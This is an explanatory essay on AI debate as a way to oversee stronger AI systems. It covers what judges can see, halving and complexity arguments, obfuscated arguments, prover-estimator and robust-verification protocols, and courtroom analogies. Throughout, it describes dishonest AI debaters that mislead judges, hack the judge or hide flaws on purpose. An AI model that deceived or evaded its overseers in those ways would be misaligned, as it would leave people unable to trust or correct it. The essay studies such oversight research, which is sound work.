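# The judge in AI debate: deciding from the debaters' arguments or investigating independently

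## What a debate is and what its judge can see

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads their arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, put the idea forward in *AI safety via debate* (2018). OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), uses choosing a holiday as an example.

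A person asks two systems, Alice and Bob, for the best place to go. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

In the 2018 account, nobody looks up Bob's last claim, that expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange runs until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, so testing the claim falls to Alice, who has every reason to object if it is wrong. That may be enough, but the true figure changes over time. The US State Department's *Updated Processing Times* (2023) listed seven to nine weeks for expedited service that March, while its *Get Your Processing Time* page listed two to three in August 2026. A judge who cannot consult either page has to work out from the argument alone which figure is current.

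### Why people want debates

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It needs raters who can recognise a good answer. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for people to judge. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest cases, answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be wrong, and someone would then have to point that out. In a debate, the systems keep criticising each other's claims until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

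*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a reader who can't judge a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment because they don't understand the science well enough. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train a model to *sound* truthful. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

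### The order of play and the judge's two jobs

In the original protocol, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whoever "said the most useful true thing". Their proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is the best way to win. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment on images, but say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

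A debate of this kind follows a single line of argument, so Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers never come up. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Alice loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This keeps debates short, but the judge sees only a small part of the relevant information, and the debaters choose which part.

Most later experimenters changed the rules by assigning each debater one of two answers to defend. They know which answer is correct, so they can score the judge. Debates commonly last three rounds, and the debaters often write each round simultaneously so that neither gets the last word.

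The judge's verdict decides the debate and also serves as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, and training adjusts the underlying model to get higher rewards in both roles. The researchers had an answer key but kept it out of the debate training because they wanted to imitate tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research or summarising very long documents.

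The second job may matter more. Irving and colleagues do not expect users to sit through debates, because once training is over the system can just give its opening answer. They also do not expect people to have time to judge every training debate, so a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of them. A judge that needs to look things up would have to do so over and over, and debaters can learn to bring about any mistake it makes again, which researchers call judge hacking. Accepting a wrong answer is also worse than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the first mistake teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

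### What to compare a debate with

A judge who gets 80% of debates right may have known 80% of the answers beforehand. One control for this is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without a debate. For questions about a particular text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this control both with and without the text. If judges do better with debate than they do alone without the text, the debaters have conveyed something useful. Any shortfall from the judge with the text is the accuracy lost by hearing about a document instead of reading it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

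Comparing debate with direct answering can't show whether the *opponent* matters, because a single adviser might have helped just as much. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge gets as much material as in a debate and the main remaining difference is the missing opponent. Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which the system is persuasive and the rater can't tell when it is wrong. It also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a consultancy judge to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

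Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because nobody would deploy a consultant told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the system choose which answer to argue for. If training rewards the system for being convincing, and the truth is easier to argue for, then even a system with bad intentions should choose the truth. A researcher who had used the 50/50 design replied that it exists to make the scores comparable. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising it at all.

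That reply seems right to me about raw accuracy, and the later numbers fit it.

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the consultant picked the correct answer on 88% of the questions that came with a source text, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88%. A more informative measure in open consultancy is how often the judge rejects the consultant's wrong choices. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline because it isolates what a critic adds when the first system is not required to defend a false answer.

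The comparisons also depend on why the judge is weaker. The debaters may have read or be able to look up something the judge hasn't seen (an information gap), or they may reason better about the same material (a skill gap). The worry behind debate is largely about skill gaps, but in 2018 no system could out-argue a person, so Irving and colleagues proposed experiments in which the debaters know more than the judge instead. Many later experiments hide a text from the judge for the same reason.

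When the judge lacks the text, a debate can help just by delivering passages from it, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that argument helps a judge reason. An unaided judge is also a poor baseline here, since it starts without the facts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir et al., 2025) proposes instead measuring how much more reward a system earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The passport claim involves only an information gap, since anyone who can open the right page can read the number. Opening a page would help much less if the judge had to find the error in a long proof.

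### What a judge can have access to

In the most basic arrangement, a transcript-only judge sees just the question and the debaters' statements. The judge can consider whether Bob's figure of two weeks sounds plausible and whether Alice disputes it. If Alice says nine weeks, the judge has two unsupported assertions. A dishonest debater could have produced the same exchange in 2023, when nine weeks was within the official range, or in 2026, when it was far outside it.

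Verified quotations give the judge some evidence to rely on. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified only if it exactly matches the source text, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. The original plan for debate already included some such guarantee. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. With this tool, Bob can quote the State Department's line on expedited processing, and the judge knows that the line exists. The judge doesn't know what the next line is, or whether a newer page has replaced this one, since the tool would also verify a quotation from the 2023 notice.

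A judge may also question the debaters. In the interactive debates of Khan and colleagues, the judge could ask for clarification or point to a sub-problem after each round. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate, with a small point deduction for each extra round. In our example, the judge could ask Bob whether the two weeks include the post. His answer may bring out something neither side had mentioned, but it still comes from a debater trying to win.

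A judge with access to the source material can read the whole passport page, including the lines that nobody quoted. Experiments on mathematics and code usually work this way, with the judge seeing both the problem and the proposed solution. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat a critic's statements as claims to verify from judges who treat them as testimony to summarise. A judge can do the latter even when it can see the evidence.

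When a judge queries an independent source, the debaters have no part in the answer. In the experiment in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the debaters had read a page about a fictional continent that the judge had not read. The judge could ask a fixed number of questions, from none to twenty, of a separate model that had the page. Each question had to ask whether the page supported a claim made in the debate, and the model could reply only yes, no or "not addressed". Theorists call a trusted source like this an oracle. If a judge asked whether expedited service takes two weeks, an oracle with the current page would have to choose one of those three replies, even though the page says "2-3 weeks".

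Tools, such as a search engine or the ability to run code, give the judge access to the most information. A judge with search can find the current processing times, see that the 2023 notice is out of date, and look up the rules for entering Indonesia if that seems worthwhile. Carro and colleagues list tool access as a kind of advantage separate from privileged information. This distinction makes sense because a judge and a debater may have read the same page while only one of them can run the program printed on it.

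### Checking a claim and looking for a missing one

A judge with access to a search engine might look up only what the debaters dispute, or might look for what they left out. A *check* is the judge's own test of a claim that a debater has made or disputed. An *investigation* is the judge's own search for evidence, including evidence that neither debater has raised. The oracle in the fictional-continent experiment is designed to allow checks but not investigations.

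A judge can settle some disputes just by looking up the answer. If Alice says in August 2026 that expedited service takes seven to nine weeks, and Bob says two to three, the judge can check the current page and see that Bob is right.

Now suppose the traveller leaves in four weeks and plans to send and receive everything by ordinary post. Bob says that expedited processing takes two to three weeks, and Alice has no reply. The judge checks the claim, finds it correct and picks Bob, but the traveller may well miss the flight. According to the State Department, processing times do not include mailing, which can take up to two weeks in each direction, so the passport could take seven weeks to arrive. Every statement in the debate was true, but to decide correctly the judge had to ask what else could delay the passport, which neither debater had raised. It is also not obvious when the judge should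 stop asking such questions. The same page offers faster delivery for a fee and appointments for people who travel within 14 days, and either might get the traveller a passport in time for the trip to Bali.

In theory, Alice should have mentioned the post, because doing so would have won the debate. But Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts in their debates between people, the debater with the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. More skilled debaters should overlook less. However, Roger suggests that even skilled AI systems on opposite sides may not try to beat each other, because training can only reinforce winning arguments that a system has tried at some point. Some facts also help neither side. If the traveller's employer has cancelled all leave for the month, Alaska and Bali are both wrong, and a debater assigned to defend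 one of them gains nothing by mentioning the cancellation.

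## The argument that the judge need check only one step

A judge who had to look for everything that could delay a passport would be doing most of the traveller's research, and the debate would save little work. The people who proposed debate had something cheaper in mind. Irving and colleagues argued that a judge can settle a dispute about a very long piece of reasoning by examining one small part of it, as long as the debaters pick the part. The argument needs four premises:

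1. A hard answer breaks down into small steps, and a wrong answer contains at least one false step.
2. A truthful debater can find a false step in the opponent's reasoning.
3. The debate narrows until the two sides disagree about that step alone.
4. The judge can check the step.

If all four premises hold, a debater who lies will lose, and the judge never has to follow the whole argument. But a judge who sees only the transcript may not satisfy the premise about the judge, because checking a step means comparing it with something other than what the debaters say.

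### Twenty halvings

Suppose Alice reports the result of a computation with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, and Bob says the result is wrong. They agree on where the computation started and on the rule that leads from each step to the next. Repeating the computation would take the judge too long, so Alice must state what was in the computer's memory halfway through, after step 524,288. If her result is wrong, an error occurred either before or after that point, and Bob says which. Suppose he picks the first half. Alice then states what was in memory after step 262,144, Bob picks a half again, and so on.

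The disputed stretch always begins with a state the debaters agree on and ends with one they disagree on. After twenty halvings, it is one step long. The judge applies the rule once and checks whether Alice's next state follows. Inventing a midpoint doesn't help Alice, because it just moves the error from one half to the other. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so a trillion steps would take about forty rounds.

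Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. Alice says how many primes there are below some very large number and how many of them are in the lower half of that range, and Bob says which half she miscounted. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until one number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether that last number is prime.

### Why debate reaches further than direct judging

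Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which questions debate can settle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the questions in the class P on its own. If an AI system can also give it evidence, such as a timetable that is supposed to meet a long list of requirements, the judge only has to check the evidence. This is direct judging, which can settle the questions in the class NP.

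Direct judging fails when no short piece of evidence exists. A list of the first player's moves can't prove that she wins a game of Go, because her second move depends on her opponent's reply. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game, and a novice can count the score. To win, Alice needs a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on to the end. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains far harder problems than NP.

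The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, and that the judge's algorithm defines what counts as correct. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that the system can solve problems the judge couldn't solve alone.

### Doubly-efficient debate

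Under the 2018 theorem, a truthful debater may have to work through exponentially many steps to win. The halving method also fails when the steps involve chance, because two honest runs of the same computation can differ. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. In its protocols, a truthful debater wins with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

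The motivating example is a long contract written by an AI system. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but it would be far too expensive to have an expert read a whole contract for each training example. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out her entire computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads that step and the entries it depends on.

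Some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent that judgement as an oracle, which can also stand for search results or sensor readings. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, whereas the judge actually asks. Since people disagree, the main protocol treats each answer as a matter of chance:

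1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the oracle would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the step counts as a yes or a no, so neither can fix the outcome.
3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure. Alice loses if the gap is too large and wins otherwise.

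The researchers give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects. The question then goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw. Until the judge samples the raters' answers (the oracle), it has only two competing assertions and cannot settle the dispute.

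The number of samples depends on K, which measures how much small errors in the oracle's probabilities can shift the final result, and not on the length of the computation. If each probability moves by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final yes moves by less than K points. The judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up, and rejects Alice's figure if it is off by 1/(4d) or more.

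Those constants are large. With K = 1, d is 150, the margin is 1/600, and the judge needs about 19.9 million samples. With K = 10, it needs about 2 billion. If the caffeine review had K = 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million independent opinions on whether a single study is flawed. Running a million-step computation once, without a debate, takes at most a million oracle questions and gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time, whereas the debate guarantees only three-fifths. At K = 1, the debate saves human judgements only if the computation would need more than about 20 million oracle questions.

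A tighter proof might lower the number, and the constants already differ in a version that the researchers checked by computer. But K can also grow with the problem, and for a computation of T steps it can be of the same order as T. Debate saves queries only while K stays well below the square root of T.

The protocol is also limited to arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. It assumes that the oracle's answers, averaged over enough samples, are right, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that most people share.

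### Reading 23 bits out of a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, in a debate where the truthful side can always secure the right verdict. The definition does not limit the length of the transcript or the power of the debaters.

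Their main theorem is that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed hint allowed for each input length, and it contains exactly the questions that efficient debate can decide. So if efficient debate can decide a question, it can do so with a judge who reads very little.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the output of a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, 1,048,576 bits in all, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, 1 bit for the output Alice claims, and 2 bits for the gate's inputs. It knows the circuit's design, so it can tell whether that output follows from those inputs. The judge reads 23 bits in total, or log₂ s + 3 bits for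 a circuit with s gates.

This is close to the minimum. If a judge reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, those bits can come from at most about a million different positions across all possible debates. A judge therefore needs about 20 queries, whatever the rules are, if the answer depends on every one of a million input bits.

The gates at the bottom of the circuit take their bits from the original input, and the judge reads these bits directly rather than relying on Alice's account of them. Otherwise the method would fail, because Alice could describe a correct computation on an input she had made up, and Bob would have no false gate to name. More generally, the definition implies that if the verdict depended only on what the debaters write, a debater who could force a win on one input could force it on every input, so the judge could never tell a yes from a no.

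The input in these theorems includes everything the answer depends on. For the passport question, it would have to include the State Department's page. The theorems assume the judge can check this input. A judge who sees only the question and the transcript can do so when the question contains all the relevant facts, as a self-contained mathematics problem does, but not when the facts are in a document the judge cannot open. The judge does not have to investigate, because Bob tells it where to look.

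### A wrong answer with no false step

These results all assume a computation fixed in advance and define an error as a departure from it. If the agreed procedure for the passport leaves out the post, Alice and Bob can follow it perfectly and still reach the wrong answer, and Bob has no false step to point to.

One remedy is to require Alice to defend completeness as well. In a variant of the 2023 protocol, Alice also proposes the plan and justifies each part of it, so Bob can dispute whether the plan is adequate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a similar rule from their 2020 debates between people. Each round included an extra question about which answer was better given everything said so far, and a debater could attack an argument that was misleading as a whole even if all its parts were true.

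Both rules turn an omission into a claim the judge can check, but only if Bob notices the omission. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a truthful debater who is skilled enough to find every omission.

### Getting a liar to stay on one point

Narrowing a debate to one step is easy to specify for a computation and much harder in ordinary language. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They abandoned their early free-form debates because these didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

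The dishonest debaters avoided the point. When one was asked whether the result would change if the ice had an uneven density, the debater claimed not to understand the question and asked another one. In response, the researchers required the debaters to pick a disputed claim, limited the next round to that claim, and had the judge decide the whole debate on the final round. The dishonest side then exploited ambiguity, which is hard to avoid in arguments of 250 characters, by reinterpreting earlier statements to suit the current dispute.

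To stop this, the researchers introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement, before it knew how the debate would develop. If the copy's answer conflicts with what the opponent says later, the debater can quote both to the judge. AI models are easy to copy in this way, but human debaters had to use teammates as stand-ins, which was awkward. In theory, cross-examination also expands the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which allows exponentially long proofs. Barnes and colleagues thought it helped in practice too, but it did not solve the next problem they found.

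### When neither debater can find the error

The problem, Barnes and Christiano found, is that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, whose conclusion both sides know to be false but in which neither can find the mistake.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and divides this into the claims that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. One of these must be false, but Bob, the honest debater, can't tell which, because if he could do so reliably he could factor the number. He has to guess at this division and again at the next.

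Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and become suspicious. They were more worried about the physics puzzles, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they studied. To build one, a debater finds a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, and then defends both parts in the same way. In a version they worked out in formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After twenty rounds, one claim in 1,048,576 is false and neither debater knows which. If Bob guesses at each of the twenty halvings that trapped Alice earlier, he ends at a true step in all but about one case in a million.

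Two honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for the physics puzzles had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree filled in, and the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. This also casts doubt on the premise that the judge can check the step, even when the step is small.

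Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This reduces the problems debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, in which one side writes out a complete proof of moderate length and a judge who may use random choices checks it. They suspected that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough to be checked this way.

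A judge who investigated by checking more steps would hardly do better. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, a judge who tests a thousand at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Random checks would therefore rarely distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one, in which every step passes. The debaters are supposed to know the subject better than the judge, so if they don't know which step to check, the judge is unlikely to know either.

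A judge can do better by ignoring the argument and testing the conclusion some other way, such as running the fast test on RSA-2048 or melting an ice cube with a bubble in it. In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies. There were conclusive videos, but their debaters couldn't find an explanation. They dropped the question because they didn't expect debate to work when the only reason for an answer is that someone has seen it happen. It would have been one of the easiest questions in the set for a judge with access to the videos.

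This kind of investigation requires the judge to be able to reach the answer independently, which isn't possible for many of the questions people want debates to settle. The judge could instead investigate whether the debaters are good at finding errors in arguments of this sort, for instance by planting errors in similar arguments. If the debaters usually find the planted errors, their failure to find one in the current argument is evidence that it is sound. According to Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater has to convince the judge that the debaters are good at finding such errors, but may know this only from an intuition built on many examples, which is hard to convey in a debate.

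### Letting Bob be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the protocol to address obfuscation but left the judge's role largely the same. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false step. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the next round deals with that subclaim.

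*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the judge's small role for general readers. In each round, the judge decides whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one, and in the last round, whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains points when Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted. The stakes rise each round, so the round in which Bob is finally shown to be wrong counts for more than all the earlier rounds combined.

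Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only a tenth. If she does this again, he is off by about a hundredth, and her reward shrinks with his error. Under the older rules, Bob lost if he knew something was wrong but couldn't say where. Here his probabilities can express that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth, on average over many questions, using a bounded multiple of her computing effort. But that multiple includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q for q subclaims, which is about 260,000 for six subclaims and a billion for ten.

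Bob can also defeat a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its parts. The guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore requires her argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. The researchers give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with a hundred steps, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 100.

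The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice whose argument is unstable. Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, admired the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples that had started the discussion. In those examples, the difficulty was telling honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge can always stay safe by rejecting both. Barnes seems to be right about them, because the new protocol protects the judge from being fooled but doesn't let the judge accept a true conclusion supported only by a fragile argument.

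In the same discussion, Irving conceded that the result also depends on Bob knowing whatever Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, or has hidden the flaw on purpose, Bob's estimates may be wrong in ways she can exploit.

In a small experiment, Guan and Hou (2026, *When Debate Fails*) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long stories, with larger models standing in for the human oracle. The debaters did not become more truthful. They settled into uninformative play or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. The result is weak evidence about how a capable model would behave, because the models were tiny by current standards and the estimator was trained directly on the oracle's labels, which departs from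 the theory.

### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for the next round. The human judge checks the last subclaim.

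Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob randomly picks one that she says supports the claim, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one she misdescribed. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object to that argument as too sensitive.

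With three levels of such claims, each resting on 99 others of which 66 are supposed to be true, a full check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, items at the bottom. In one run of the debate, the judge checks a single item, and the run exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 runs are enough to expose it with 99% probability.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy here on every question, whatever the other debater does. But in the prover-estimator protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for answers without using anything about how people reach them. An argument with d levels and sensitivity ρ needs on the order of ρᵈ queries.

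In the million-step computation, each halving divides a claim into two parts that must both be true, so ρ = 2. With twenty levels, this requires on the order of 2²⁰ queries, about as many as there are steps. Halving took so little work earlier in this section only because Bob could rerun the computation and see which half was wrong. If he can't, a long chain of steps that must all be right is among the worst kinds of argument for a debate, and the best kinds rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

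### Doing without the opponent

Bob's strategy for the 99 papers doesn't require him to know where the error is. He works out the odds from Alice's argument and draws at random. A judge with a computer could presumably do the same, so finding the flaws in an argument that is stable enough to survive obfuscation may not require an opponent.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) had already developed this idea in July, in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Two copies of a model have equal abilities, but training might not make either of them truthful. So they ask when a judge can verify the work of a single untrusted system.

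Cryptographers have long known how to verify ordinary computations without checking every step. Their methods depend on knowing how each step works internally, so they fail when the computation consults an oracle, such as human judgement or the web. Earlier researchers also proved that no efficient method can exist for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the judge has to check them all.

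Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In outline, the AI system commits to a full list of the questions it asked the oracle and the answers it received. The judge then asks the oracle a few of the same questions and compares the answers with the list. A mathematical proof shows that the rest of the computation follows from the list. In the most efficient version, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε queries, or on the order of a hundred if the result stays the same with 1% of the answers wrong. If the oracle has a particular algebraic structure, one query is enough.

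The paper argues that robustness is natural to require when the oracle is human judgement, since people make mistakes anyway, and that one can often create it by asking several people or rephrasing the question. This works best when the mistakes are independent, because people who share a misconception will tend to give the same wrong answer.

Without an opponent, the judge relies more heavily on its own access to the oracle. In a debate, Bob tells the judge which step to check. Here the judge itself chooses which entries to check against the oracle, which the AI system does not control. But every question it asks is on the system's list, so it still isn't looking for evidence that nobody has raised.

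### Checking evidence the judge may not see

Sometimes the judge cannot have that access because the evidence is secret. An employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights without seeing their medical records. A company may want proof that a rival's new molecule has the claimed properties, while the rival wants to keep its structure secret. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked in October whether a judge can verify such claims while learning only that the evidence supports them.

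They proved that no general method exists, even if the judge may work for longer than the original computation took. The case of the molecule shows why. Suppose the claim is that some molecule passes every test in a series. The judge can check a particular molecule only by submitting its structure to the laboratory, so a judge who checks the right one must know the secret. If the judge never checks the right one, a cheat can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed and produce messages just like those of an honest system.

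A second debater does not solve this. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. Chiesa and colleagues proved that even if only the honest debater knows it, some computations have no protocol that keeps the secret from the opponent and the judge, even when both follow the rules.

They do offer a way round the problem, which is to have the oracle sign its answers. The laboratory attaches a digital signature to each test result, and anyone with the laboratory's public key can confirm that it is genuine without repeating the test. With signed answers and standard cryptographic tools, a single AI system can prove to a judge that secret evidence supports its conclusion, and the judge can check the proof quickly. This method needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation.

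Like verified quotations, signed answers can be genuine but out of date. The judge also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key safe.

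## What courts and economic models show about judges who do not investigate

Legal scholars distinguish two kinds of court procedure by who looks for the evidence. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) explains that in an adversarial court, the parties bring the evidence, call the witnesses and challenge each other's case. The judge keeps order, decides what evidence to admit, and gives the verdict or leaves it to a jury. The United States, Britain and India use this system. In an inquisitorial court, common in France, Italy and Latin America, the judge leads the inquiry and questions the witnesses, and the lawyers mostly react.

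Real courts mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. French criminal cases begin with inquisitorial methods and move to cross-examination later. In American federal courts, an official compiles a report for the judge before sentencing. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the research on the two procedures in 1977, pointed out that in Europe, too, the lawyers are mainly the ones who suggest what evidence to present. The larger difference is that European judges do most of the questioning. Some reformers want to give judges in adversarial systems a more active role. The Law Association of New Zealand describes proposals by the judge Ray Finkelstein to let judges call witnesses in civil cases and control the appointment of experts.

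A transcript-only judge in an AI debate is more passive than any of these, since even a jury sees the exhibits.

### When two interested parties are enough

Suppose a buyer claims that a used car had faulty brakes when the seller handed it over. Before the trial, the judge thinks the brakes were equally likely to be faulty or sound. A garage inspected the car on the day of the sale, and its report settles the question. Either party may show the judge the report or withhold it, but neither can forge one.

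If the buyer and the seller both have a copy, the judge will always see it, because the buyer will produce it if the brakes were faulty and the seller will if they were sound. The judge doesn't need to know about cars or be suspicious of either side.

If only the seller has a copy of the report, a judge who knows the seller has it can treat silence as an admission that the report is bad, because a seller with a good report would show it. A judge who draws no conclusion from silence will often be wrong.

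*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a judge who relies on verifiable information from the parties. If the judge understands the parties' motives and knows what kind of information they could have, competition between them may be unnecessary. Competition does not generally make up for a judge's lack of sophistication or knowledge, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

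The cancelled leave in the passport example fails that condition, since neither debater wants it known.

### What to conclude when nobody produces the report

The parties may also fail to find the evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two parties with one who relies on his own investigation. Shin assumed that the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, but the adversarial procedure did strictly better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the right party.

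In the car example, suppose the seller has an 80% chance of finding the garage's report and the buyer has a 40% chance. If the brakes were faulty, only the buyer would show the report, so the judge sees nothing 60% of the time. If they were sound, only the seller would show it, so the judge sees nothing 20% of the time. The judge is therefore three times as likely to see no report if the brakes were faulty than if they were sound, and should find for the buyer when neither side shows one.

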